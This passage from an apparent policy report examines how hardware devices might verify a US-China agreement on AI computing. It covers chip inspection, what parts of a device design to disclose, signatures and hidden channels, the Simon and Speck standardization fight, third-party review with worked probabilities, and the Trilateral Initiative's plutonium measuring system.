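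Brotz's main example is a printed circuit board, which has components that people can see. Advanced AI chips are much harder to inspect. A leading accelerator has roughly a hundred billion transistors or more, whose smallest features are only nanometres across, under many layers of wiring. Examiners have to strip the layers away one by one and image them with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. A country with ten thousand accelerators could tolerate losing sixty, the sample in the example above. But reconstructing all sixty completely would take a huge amount of laboratory work, so examiners might look closely at only a small part of each chip and could miss an alteration elsewhere.

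The finished chip also differs from the design for innocent reasons, because manufacturers adjust shapes so that they print correctly and add dummy pieces of metal to keep the layers flat. The examiners' software has to distinguish a harmful change from thousands of harmless ones. Some harmful changes are barely visible in the images. For example, a factory can disable part of a circuit by changing the impurities in a few transistors, without moving any wires.

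Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of dedicated verification blocks with published designs would reduce the examiners' work, because they could concentrate on those blocks. They would still have to establish that no circuit in the unpublished part of the chip can read the blocks' keys or bypass them. Images of the hardware also don't show its software. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, note that programmable components make authentication and certification harder. A chip that passes every comparison can receive new software the next day. The owner can have the chip report a fingerprint of the software it is running, but then he is relying on the chip itself for an accurate report.

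Scher and Thiergart warn that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research before use, and they say that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for them. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in separate monitoring devices, which engineers could attach to existing accelerators and design mainly for security. Such a device could probably use an older manufacturing process with fewer and larger transistors, which would give a laboratory a much better chance of checking all of it.

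## Disclosing part of the design

China can't compare a chip with its design unless it has at least part of the design. American officials could classify the whole device, or they could go through it part by part and release what they safely can. They would then have to decide whether to release the signing keys, the algorithm that uses them, the chip's logic, the firmware (the software built into the device), the sensors that detect tampering, the list of known weaknesses, and the design rationale, which records why the designers made their choices. These items differ greatly in how much China needs them and how much their disclosure would harm the United States.

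### Keys and algorithms

A signing key is a long secret number that the device uses to add a digital signature to each report. Anyone who has the key can forge reports, so a state must never obtain the keys of the devices in its own data centres. China loses very little by this, because it can read the reports and check the signatures without the key. But it needs to know where the keys came from and whether anybody has copies. An American official with a copy of a key from a Chinese data centre could forge a signed report that China had broken the agreement.

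Copied keys are a bigger problem for devices in American data centres. If the factory loads the keys, the US government could keep copies and sign whatever figures it liked. Chinese inspectors would therefore want each device to create its own key after they had examined it. The inspectors could instead load the keys themselves, but then China could forge evidence against the United States.

The algorithm is the procedure that turns a report and a key into a signature. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and cryptographers have mostly followed him since. Only the key has to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, whereas replacing an algorithm may mean re-equipping everybody who uses it. Each device can have its own key, so stealing one key compromises only one device. Designers can also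 calculate how long it would take to guess a key, but not how long an algorithm will stay secret.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, accepts this principle for ciphers it wants others to use. Its *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* states that experts agree on a cipher's security only after thorough study, which requires the full details of the algorithm. The same document mentions "classified solutions" for government systems, so the agency does not apply the principle to everything it builds.

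If the verification device uses a public signature standard, the United States reveals no secrets by naming it. If the device uses a military algorithm, disclosing it might endanger other systems that use it, but the designers can avoid this by choosing a different algorithm. There seems to be no good reason to put a secret algorithm in a device meant for a rival's data centres. China could not check the signatures itself and would suspect that the algorithm also did something else.

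Naming the algorithm leaves most of the device unexplained. The NSA treats an algorithm's security as a mathematical question and the security of its implementation as an engineering one. A device can use an excellent algorithm and still leak its key through its timing, power use or radio emissions.

### Reports that the host can read

Cryptographers worked out how to use a secret key with messages that are not secret while planning how to monitor nuclear tests. Each side would have observation posts on the other's territory that sent readings home. The host would worry that a post was being used to spy, and the inspecting party would worry that the host was changing the readings. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper about work at Sandia, describes the host and the monitor as "mutually distrusting (and presumed deceitful)" parties who both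 have to trust the same system.

Encrypting the readings would protect them from the host but would also stop the host from seeing what the post was sending. The alternative is to send the message unencrypted with a signature attached. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, credits Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, with first studying this approach, called message authentication without secrecy. Authentication here means proving where a message came from, which is only part of what arms controllers mean by the word.

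Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, suits this purpose well because it uses two related keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key can only check them. Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, lists test-ban detectors among the uses of digital signatures, next to electronic mail and counterfeit-proof currency. A typical arrangement works as follows:

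1. The inspecting party supplies a sensor and a signing unit in an enclosure that detects tampering. The unit creates a private key, which never leaves it, and a public key, which goes to both states and to anyone else who may have to settle a dispute.
2. The sensor takes a reading. The unit adds the time and a serial number, then signs the whole message.
3. The message goes to the host first. The host reads it, confirms that it contains only the agreed data, and checks the signature with the public key.
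4. The host sends the message on, and the inspecting party checks the signature with the same public key.

If the host changes a single digit, the signature no longer matches, and the host can't make a new one without the private key. If the host holds back a message, the inspecting party sees a gap in the serial numbers. The host can still stop the reports, but the inspecting party will notice. The inspecting party can't invent a violation either, if it has no copy of the private key.

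China could hold each monthly report from an AI device and send it at an agreed hour. The Americans could then learn nothing about the workload from exactly when the device produced the report.

A newer project for monitoring warheads goes further and lets the host delete parts of the data. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and gives them to the host. The host can review and redact the data before forwarding the rest to the inspecting party, which should still be able to tell that what it receives is authentic. The paper reports progress on a device in development, so it is not evidence that any state has accepted one.

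Signatures protect readings only after the sensor has taken them. The Sandia paper on trustworthy data assumes a working data-acquisition system and limits its scope to the forging, altering or resending of that system's output. A signed count of computing operations could be authentic and still wrong if the counter was faulty or the operator had moved the work to another building.

### The missile silos

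The signatures themselves also have a weakness, which Simmons found while looking at an American plan for counting missiles. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan was useless if Moscow also learned the locations, because the Americans wanted to move the missiles among the silos so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all.

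Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors and a Soviet-designed cryptographic module. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would return "missile" or "no missile" with a signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. The Soviets would add up the answers to get the total number of missiles. The Americans would see every answer before it left and could confirm that it did not identify the silo.

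Simmons realised that the signatures could carry a hidden channel. The module's designer might be able to put extra information into a valid signature, and the Americans would not notice it when they checked the message. More generally, he warns that whenever a system adds redundant information to a message, to detect errors or to prove where the message came from, somebody may be able to use that information to communicate secretly.

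A hidden message could be short. Ten bits can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, which is enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The earliest hidden channels that Simmons describes held only a couple of bits. At two bits per answer, a module could reveal its silo in five answers, as long as the missile did not move in the meantime. By 1998, a signature in the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

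The NSA apparently thought the weakness was real in theory but easy to prevent in practice. The United States never built the system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost. Accounts differ about which missile the system was for, though the cryptographic point is the same either way. Simmons names the Minuteman, and later retellings connect the plan with SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic arms. Some readers doubt that SALT II required such a count of Minuteman missiles and suspect that the plan was for the MX, a newer missile that the United States also considered moving between shelters.

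An AI verification device could have the same weakness. If it hid 200 bits in each monthly report, it would need over three billion years to leak a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters. But it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in two months, and the key might unlock copies of the model that a spy had obtained elsewhere. To protect itself, China would have to know how the device produces its signatures, which depends on the firmware and the chip. Reading the reports and knowing the name of the algorithm would not be enough.

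Desmedt proposed a more active role for the host country in treaty verification. It would take part in the exchange that proves a message authentic, altering the exchange to remove hidden content while keeping the proof valid. He claimed that this almost completely eliminated the hidden channel. His version for signatures that a third party could check later was less practical.

### Authenticators for nuclear test monitoring

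Sandia turned some of these ideas into hardware. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a Treaty Data Authentication Module that used the Digital Signature Standard, which the US government's standards institute had published as a draft the year before. The module used a commercial Motorola signal processor, fit into ordinary computers of the time, and followed the institute's public security guidelines for cryptographic hardware. Its developers thought public-key methods were important for both bilateral and multilateral treaties. They showed that an authenticator could work without a secret algorithm, but they did not show that Moscow would accept it.

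Another, more controversial Sandia device of the period was a data authenticator for a seismic verification system. William Payne, a Sandia employee, wrote a 185-page report on it in 1992. According to a mailing-list post, *Seismic Data Authenticator*, the report describes the design in detail and mentions deficient cryptographic algorithms that the NSA had supplied. Sandia dismissed Payne, who later pursued litigation, so he had a personal stake in the dispute. The post is also a weak source because it links the device to the START treaties, which limited missiles and bombers, although seismic data would normally be used to verify a test ban.

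No independent test of the algorithm seems to be public, so Payne's claim that the NSA supplied something inadequate remains an allegation. It is not evidence that the agency did so on purpose. If the algorithm had been public, outside cryptographers could have settled whether it was adequate.

The record is better for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but its International Monitoring System already runs stations around the world, including in the United States, Russia and China. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommended public-key authentication for a treaty with many members. If all the members shared one secret key, any of them could forge a reading, but it is safe to give them all the public key.

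*Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports that by 1999 the network required data authentication before it would certify a station. Sandia had already demonstrated the method for seismic and infrasound stations. It now added signatures to a station that collects radioactive particles from the air and emails its results. The proposed format was S/MIME, an open standard that commercial mail programs already supported. Not every component was open, because the signing took place on a FORTEZZA card, a security card from an NSA programme.

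In the demonstration, the data centre could verify readings from the station, and the station could verify commands from the data centre, including a command to replace its keys. An AI device that accepted updates or licences from abroad would also need to verify them, or anyone who imitated the sender could control it.

This network is the strongest evidence that rival states will accept an authentication system whose messages they can read and whose methods are mostly public. But hosting a station that records ground tremors or filters air is much less sensitive than hosting a device wired to a military AI system.

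### Chip logic and firmware

The United States has been in China's position. Around 2000, Russia was expected to build measuring equipment for a plutonium store at Mayak, and American monitors would rely on that equipment's results. Russia was thus both the designer state and the inspected party. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Departments of Defense and Energy, sets out what the Americans should ask for.

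They asked for practically everything. The only way to authenticate such equipment, they wrote, "is to have complete openness in all hardware and software". For the software, the list included:

- the complete source code, with comments that explain each operation
- the finished program in the form that the machine runs
- copies of the compilers (the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run) and of all the libraries
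- instructions for building the program, and explanations of the algorithms

The American team would compile the source code itself and compare the result with the program Russia had supplied and the one in the machine. All three would have to match exactly. This comparison catches a supplier who discloses harmless source code and installs something else. The compilers are on the list because a dishonest compiler can add a function that is not in the source code.

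For the hardware, Geelhood and colleagues wanted circuit diagrams, parts lists, the code in every programmable component, and the purchase history of the parts down to lot numbers. For any custom chip, they also wanted the layout, the production data and the masks (the patterns a factory uses to print the circuits). They preferred components that did one job and had no spare functions. Unused memory could hold unexamined software, and how long an operator pressed a button could act as a trigger. They considered ordinary operating systems generally impossible to authenticate, so they preferred not to use one.

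They also argued that if the monitors cannot establish that the equipment is credible, they are taking the host's word for it, and it would be cheaper to take the host's word about the plutonium instead. The same is true of a sealed American device in an American data centre. China would be relying on American honesty whether it accepted the device's readings or a letter from the United States with the monthly figures.

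These guidelines record what American specialists wanted, not what Russia agreed to provide, and opening demands in a negotiation may well exceed what a side would settle for. Still, the guidelines make it awkward for the United States to tell China that a secret design is good enough.

The designer state would probably lose less by disclosing the chip logic than it might expect, because a rival that can take units apart will reconstruct much of it anyway. Disclosure saves the rival time and gives it a more accurate copy. The loss is bigger when the same chip contains a company's trade secrets, unless the verification circuits sit in a separate block, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Scher and Thiergart see open-source processors such as OpenTitan, a public design for a small security chip, as some precedent for mutual confidence, but note that these are far slower than advanced AI hardware.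 That matters less for a verification block, which needs much less speed than the accelerator it monitors.

The designer state faces a harder choice over whether to disclose the firmware. The device can erase its firmware when somebody breaks in, so keeping it secret works for a while, and a Chinese team with the source code would find faults sooner than one without it. But engineers can fix firmware by sending an update, and China would look in the source code for a hidden channel or a secret command. Without the source code, the engineers who certify the device could only test it from the outside.

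Baker and colleagues think that extensive design disclosure, combined with checks on the finished hardware, might address one side's distrust of suppliers. They also warn that a flawed security feature inside AI chips could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Disclosure before mass production is therefore safer for both sides, since a fault that Chinese engineers find in a prototype requires only a redesign.

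### Tamper sensors and known weaknesses

Kerckhoffs's principle works poorly for physical protection. An attacker who knows an encryption algorithm still has to guess a 128-bit key. But suppose a thin mesh of wires surrounds the device and an alarm goes off when somebody cuts one. An attacker who knows that the mesh has a gap near the power connector can drill there. Every unit has the gap in the same place, and the designer can't move it once the devices are in use. Nobody can calculate how many years it would take to defeat the mesh, as they can for guessing a key.

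Engineers can partly restore the principle by making each unit physically different. If manufacturing gives every mesh slightly different electrical properties, the device can measure its own mesh and derive a key from the result. An attacker could then know the whole design without knowing the properties of a particular mesh, and drilling into the mesh would change them. This helps only to the extent that the variations are unpredictable and hard to measure from outside.

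China has good reasons to ask what the sensors are, though it does not need the exact position of each one. A vibration sensor that detects drilling might also pick up conversation in the room. If the device destroys the accelerator after an alarm, the operators will want to know whether a power failure or high temperatures could set off the alarm. The United States could state what each sensor measures, where the readings go, and the range of temperature, voltage and vibration within which it guarantees the device will not react. It could keep the alarm thresholds secret and set them some distance outside the guaranteed range. Chinese engineers could test the guarantee on units they were willing to lose.

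Releasing the list of known weaknesses would help a cheat most directly, and China would hardly expect to be shown an unrepaired way to falsify reports. But some faults endanger the host, for example by letting a criminal into the data centre's network, and China would want to hear about those at once. Unfortunately, a single fault can do both kinds of damage, since someone who can run their own code inside the device may be able to change its reports and also read the owner's data.

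Secrecy about faults has another drawback, because an accidental fault is hard to distinguish from a deliberate one. If China finds a weakness that the Americans knew about and did not mention, they will have trouble convincing China that they were only waiting for the repair. A fixed deadline for disclosing each fault, repaired or not, would make that explanation more believable but would sometimes force the United States to reveal a fault that can still be exploited.

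### Simon and Speck

China could study a complete design without its rationale, so the rationale may seem the least important part to disclose. Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the NSA, are a good test of this. The agency published them in full in June 2013. They encrypt data on very small devices, such as the radio tags that identify goods in a warehouse. In 2014 the United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has members from over 160 countries and whose standards matter in trade disputes.

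Many delegates remembered Dual EC, an earlier NSA algorithm for generating random numbers. The algorithm was public, and ISO had adopted it in 2005, but the NSA had never properly explained certain constants in it. In 2007 mathematicians in private industry showed that the algorithm could hide a back door, because whoever had chosen those constants might be able to predict its output. ISO withdrew its endorsement after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption.

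Designers of a new cipher normally explain which attacks they tried, why they expect those attacks to fail, and how they chose each number in the design. This saves other cryptographers from repeating failed attacks and lets them compare new ones with what the designers expected. The NSA gave no such explanation for Simon and Speck in 2013. When ISO experts asked for one in 2015, a designer replied that providing it was not the designers' job. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, summarize the agency's position as "can't release internal analysis". Both men took part in the meetings and were critical of the NSA, so their account gives only one side.

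Opposition came largely from US allies. Norway and Germany objected in the first consultation, and the two countries in favour were the United States and Russia. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn, "I don't trust the designers" (*Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, 2017). Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but even he said that trust in US government participants had disappeared.

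The first ballot of national bodies closed in early 2017 with 15 votes in favour, 8 against and 26 abstentions. The votes in favour were one short of two-thirds of the votes cast. Several of the bodies that voted against cited the missing rationale among their reasons. The Americans then distributed a 22-page explanation and withdrew the smaller and weaker versions of the ciphers. The explanation became public in June 2017 as *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017).

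Critics found that the security section mostly cited outsiders' work and did not describe the NSA's own attempts to break the ciphers. They argued most about the number of rounds. These ciphers scramble data by repeating a simple operation, and each repetition is a round. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the security margin is the share of rounds they still can't break. The NSA claimed a margin of more than 25% for every version.

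The strongest version of Simon has 72 rounds. By the NSA's figures, a useful statistical pattern survives 37 rounds when an attacker follows a single path through the cipher, and combining many paths might increase that by 50% at worst. If the attacker can also add one round at each end, the attack reaches

37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds

which leaves a margin of only about 20%. The critics' figures for some other versions were lower still, and none for Speck was above about 18%. The NSA answered that they had mistaken a very cautious upper limit for an estimate. After revision, the paper gave 25% as the more accurate figure, so the attack reaches about 48 rounds and the margin rises to 33%. In support, Beaulieu and colleagues cited published research and an internal analysis that the agency did not release. Outsiders could do the arithmetic but could not check the number that decided it.

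The second ballot went 15 to 7, just over two-thirds, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed. At an October 2017 meeting in Berlin, experts asked the NSA whether it had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. Its representatives refused to answer. The third ballot went 14 to 8. At an April 2018 meeting in Wuhan, 8 of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue, and 4 abstained.

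The working group said that the designers had refused requests for more information and that it did not sufficiently understand the ciphers' security. It added that cancelling the project was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* emphasises this point, and notes that a majority had voted in favour at every ballot and that more than 70 papers had analysed the ciphers. It also states that the NSA knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them. That statement largely answers the second question from Berlin, but it came after the project had ended.

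There is no good evidence that the ciphers contain a back door, and the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that they do in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018). ISO also did not reject the ciphers for every purpose. In November 2018 it published standards for their use in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different committee was responsible for these standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in April 2024.

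The missing rationale was only one reason for the defeat. Delegates lost little by rejecting Simon and Speck because other good ciphers were available, and people were annoyed that two of the NSA's designers edited the proposal. A state that rejected an AI verification device might lose a whole agreement. On the other hand, Simon and Speck are simple enough to describe on a page, and dozens of academics had studied them for years. A verification device would be far more complicated, and its designer would be asking a rival, not an ally, to accept it without the explanation.

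The NSA's refusal also shows that a designer state fears exposing its intelligence capabilities. An honest list of attempted attacks reveals how good its code-breakers are, and the rationale for a verification device might reveal what its intelligence agencies can already see. The government could reduce this risk by writing a separate rationale for the rival that gives an engineering reason for every choice and leaves out the intelligence assessments. It would have to write this during the design work, because an explanation written years later, under pressure, is less convincing. American officials had already had a longer delay in explaining DES, a 1970s cipher.

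### A disclosure schedule for an AI device

The table illustrates how the United States might divide up its device for China. No government has proposed this division. It assumes that the verification circuits are in a separate block of the chip and that the device only sends reports and cannot disable anything.

| Part | What China receives | When | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and report format | Everything, using public standards | Before negotiations on the device begin | Nothing |
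| Design rationale | An engineering reason for each choice, and the attacks that the designers tried | With each part of the design | Intelligence assessments |
| Chip logic | Design code, layout and masks for the verification block and its connections | Before mass production | The rest of the accelerator, as far as it cannot affect the block |
| Firmware | Source code, compilers and build instructions | Six months before installation, and 30 days before each update | Nothing |
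| Tamper sensors | What each sensor measures, where its readings go, and the safe operating range | Six months before installation | Exact positions and alarm thresholds |
| Signing keys | The public keys, and a chance to watch each device create its own pair | At installation | The private keys, from both governments |
| Known weaknesses | Faults that endanger the host at once, and all others after repair | Within 180 days of discovery at the latest | Unrepaired ways to cheat, until the deadline |

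The United States discloses the public parts first because doing so does it almost no harm and gives Chinese engineers time to practise. The engineers could write their own signature-checking program before anyone had agreed to install a device. The United States has to disclose the chip logic before mass production, while the designers can still change it.

The 30-day review period for updates is a compromise. If the device needed a new version every three months, as the flexHEG designers have considered, a longer review would keep Chinese engineers constantly busy. But an urgent repair can't always wait a month. The two sides could agree that an operator may install the repair immediately or switch the device off and accept a visit from inspectors in the meantime.

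The row on chip logic contains the most doubtful condition, because China can't confirm from the block's design alone that the rest of the accelerator doesn't interfere with it. Moving the verification circuits to a separate chip would make the boundary easier to inspect, though the accelerator could still send that chip misleading data. The secret alarm thresholds are easier to accept for devices in Chinese data centres, where the Americans bear most of the risk that badly chosen thresholds will let somebody break in unnoticed. For devices in American data centres, China bears that risk, and the people most likely to break in already know the thresholds.

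## Review by a trusted third party

Even under a generous disclosure schedule, China would not learn the alarm thresholds or the unrepaired faults, and the United States might withhold much more. American officials could instead show the secret parts to a third party that both governments accept. These reviewers would examine the design and tell China what they concluded but not what they saw, acting in effect as an information barrier.

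### How a review would work

No arms control treaty appears to have used a trusted third party to review a secret verification device, so the procedure has to be worked out from similar cases and common sense.

The two governments would first agree on questions specific enough for reviewers to answer usefully, such as whether the device can send anything except the monthly figure, whether anybody can alter the count, and whether a remote command can stop the accelerators. "Is the device safe?" would be too vague. The governments would then choose the reviewers, and each could veto the other's candidates. The United States could also block any candidate less visibly, by refusing them a security clearance.

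The reviewers would need everything that Geelhood and colleagues wanted from Russia, including the source code, the compilers and the masks for the chip. They would also need the right to ask for more, because if American officials decide which documents are relevant, the reviewers can vouch only for those documents.

The United States would probably insist that the reviewers work in a guarded building on American soil and leave their notes and phones there. They should bring their own tools, because a doctored analysis program could hide a circuit as effectively as a doctored chip. The reviewers could speak more freely at a laboratory in another country, but American officials would have to send classified files abroad.

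American censors would want to read the report before China did. If they could edit it, China would not know whether favourable findings were the reviewers' own. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the report's format in advance, so that officials could suppress the whole report but not soften it. The reviewers would answer each question with yes, no or "could not determine", and they would list any dissenting members and every request for information that the Americans had refused.

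Finally, someone has to check that the chips delivered to China match the reviewed design. The reviewers can compute a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. China could not check the fingerprint by copying the firmware from a delivered unit, because it would then have the secret file. Instead, Chinese officials would pick units at random from the delivery, and the reviewers would take them apart and compare them with the files they had studied. Because this checks only a sample, it could miss altered units. It also requires a laboratory that can image chips and reviewers who remain available long after they have read the documents.

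Los Alamos scientists worked out many of these steps for nuclear inspections. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, proposed written specifications for every custom piece of software, tests that everyone approved before installation, and a program to confirm at each inspection that the software had not changed since the parties last verified it. Locks, seals and cameras would protect the hardware between inspections. But they wanted all parties to review and accept the source code themselves, so no party would have had to rely on a third-party reviewer.

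### Choosing the reviewers

An international agency is the obvious candidate, because it has permanent staff, a legal status that states recognise and rules about confidential information, and it would still exist when the device needed a second review. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. No comparable agency exists for AI, and the IAEA itself is poorly suited to working in nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2012) considered who should verify a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons. It concluded that the IAEA would be hindered in nuclear-armed states unless its mandate and practices changed, and proposed a new body designed for that treaty.

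States may also be unwilling to delegate the judgement. According to a 2018 memo for the Stanton Foundation on nuclear disarmament, all participating states, with and without weapons, may want a direct role in deciding whether others comply, and all will need access to information they trust. An agency that reads a secret design and gives China a one-page verdict provides neither a direct role in the decision nor access to such information.

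A laboratory in a neutral state would be quicker to set up. A university or a national standards institute could do the work under contract, and a small country may value its reputation for impartiality more than any favour from Washington. But the laboratory would have to withstand pressure from two very large trading partners, and its own government might be tempted to use what it learned about the device.

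On a mixed panel, each side names some of the members, perhaps three apiece, and both accept the chair. China would then have reviewers it had chosen itself, but the United States would dislike having them go home knowing how the device works. It would also fear that a Chinese member might claim to have found a backdoor that did not exist. The panel could guard against that by requiring anyone who claims to have found a fault to demonstrate it to the other members, since a real fault can usually be reproduced. Members could not show in the same way that the device has no faults.

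### What a clean report is worth

How much a favourable report should reassure China depends on the reviewers' skill and on whether they are free to report what they find. In an illustrative calculation, this freedom matters at least as much as skill.

Suppose that China thinks it 30% likely that the device contains a backdoor. An honest panel would find a backdoor 80% of the time, and it never reports one that isn't there. (This last assumption, that there are no false alarms, keeps the arithmetic simple.) A clean report can then come about in two ways. Either there is a backdoor and the panel missed it, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or there is no backdoor, which has a probability of 0.70. After a clean report, the chance of a backdoor is

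0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08

China's estimate has fallen from 30% to about 8%, which might well be low enough to install the device.

Now suppose that China also thinks it 50% likely that the United States has captured the panel, by choosing loyal members, threatening their careers or controlling what they see. A captured panel always reports that the device is clean. If there is a backdoor, the chance of a clean report is now

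0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.60

and the chance of a backdoor after a clean report is

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 0.20

The same report from the same experts now lowers the estimate only to about 20%. Hiring better experts would barely help, because the estimate would still be about 18% even if an honest panel never missed a backdoor. If an honest panel still found 80% of backdoors but China thought capture only 10% likely, the estimate would fall to about 11%.

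The 20% is probably too low, because it assumes capture is equally likely whether or not there is a backdoor. A government that has hidden something has more reason to control the people looking for it. If China thinks the United States would capture the panel 80% of the time when there is a backdoor, a clean report leaves China's estimate of the chance of a backdoor at about 26%, only slightly lower than before the review.

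Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The 80% is especially uncertain, because there is no record of how often experts find a deliberately hidden function in a modern chip. But the mixed panel does better whatever the exact figures, because China has little reason to think that Washington has captured the members China named. When the United States government invited a few American cryptographers to examine Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher, it was trying to reassure its own public, so it didn't need reviewers named by a rival.

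### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in September 1996, is the closest arms control has come to a third-party review of secrets. It examined how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. The United States had already placed ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary IAEA safeguards in 1993. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project throughout its six years, points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States could have withdrawn this material at will. Under the new scheme, a state would choose what to submit but could not take the material back for weapons.

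Much of this material was still in the form of weapon components, whose shape, mass and composition were secret. Melting them down first and submitting ordinary metal would have been expensive, and Shea warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that decades could pass before the material was ready. So the three parties looked for a way to verify it in its classified form. The inspectors could not simply measure it, because both states had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to help any non-nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors come from many such states.

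The parties considered four options, from least to most ambitious. The agency could accept only unclassified material. It could accept material in classified forms without trying to establish that it came from warheads. It could confirm that an object was a warhead or a particular part of one. Or it could start earlier and watch warheads being removed from missiles. The parties chose the second option, which was difficult but seemed achievable. An inspector could therefore state that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium had ever been in a bomb.

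Every measurement method that the parties reviewed would have revealed weapon secrets through its raw data, so they chose a machine with an information barrier. It would show only whether the object passed three tests:

- It contains plutonium.
- It has less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons-grade material.
- It contains more plutonium than an agreed minimum.

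### The measuring system

The machine became known as AVNG, for attribute verification by neutron and gamma measurement. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its design. The paper's American, Russian and IAEA contributors had worked out the requirements together.

One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which reveal the proportions of the different kinds of plutonium. Another counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, which come mostly from plutonium-240, whose atoms occasionally split by themselves. Finding the total mass requires both detectors. If the neutrons indicate about 230 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6% of the total, the object contains 230 / 0.066 ≈ 3,500 grams of plutonium. The machine compares this figure with the minimum,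 lights a green or red lamp and discards the figure.

Langner and colleagues wanted a machine with as little in it as possible. The software would be stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and all secret data would stay in memory that goes blank when the power goes off. The machine would have no disk drives, and the operator could only press a few simple switches. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", would cut the power if anyone opened a door during a secret measurement.

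The machine would also have two modes. In the open mode, the inspector could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data on a screen. In the secure mode, only the lamps would work. A successful test in the open mode is reassuring only if the machine behaves identically in the secure mode, so the designers kept the measuring equipment from receiving any signal about which mode was in use. This is a sensible defence against Tolk's hidden switch, because without that signal it is harder to rig the equipment to give false results in only one mode.

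American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated the first to the other parties at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second, outside the formal initiative, to Russian experts the following summer. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* reports that the second prototype measured a classified plutonium object. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors chose which samples the Americans would measure again, saw the watchdog shut the system down, and could then walk up to the equipment and question its builders.

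Some intermittent faults in the prototypes occurred in the secure mode but not in the open mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for them because the secure mode hid the information they needed. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. That would be convenient, but an inspector would then have to trust another channel that only the host could read. The faults also show that a machine can unintentionally behave differently in its two modes.

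### Certifying and authenticating it

*AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that the United States paid for the version meant for actual use, and that VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, designed and built it. It was intended for the plutonium store at Mayak, for which Geelhood and colleagues had wanted complete openness.

Shea explained in 2001 that each state would have to manufacture the instruments used on its own territory, and its security officials would certify them. The IAEA would then have to authenticate a machine that the inspected state had built, and it could not follow its normal practices. The contracts included plutonium samples that would pass some tests and fail others, so inspectors could check the lamps against known answers. Shea still called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

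The parties considered having the IAEA supply the machines instead. Russian and American officials would then have examined them by secret methods, possibly for as long as eighteen months. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that if a state disliked what it found, it might neither explain why nor return the equipment. A more workable idea was for the state to build several copies and let the IAEA take one away, which is close to the joint procedure that Los Alamos scientists proposed in 2012. The working group eventually agreed that all three parties should help design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment, but the initiative ended before they had done so.

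Under the Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA was to trust a machine's results about a secret object in a container. The agency helped write the machine's specifications and could expect to examine it closely. Only the container's contents were off limits. With a classified AI device, the machine itself is secret, and China would have to believe a reviewer who had examined it. The Initiative is therefore good evidence that nuclear rivals will consider an outside body and a yes-or-no answer, but hardly any evidence that they will accept an outsider's word about equipment they cannot examine.

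### The demonstration at Sarov

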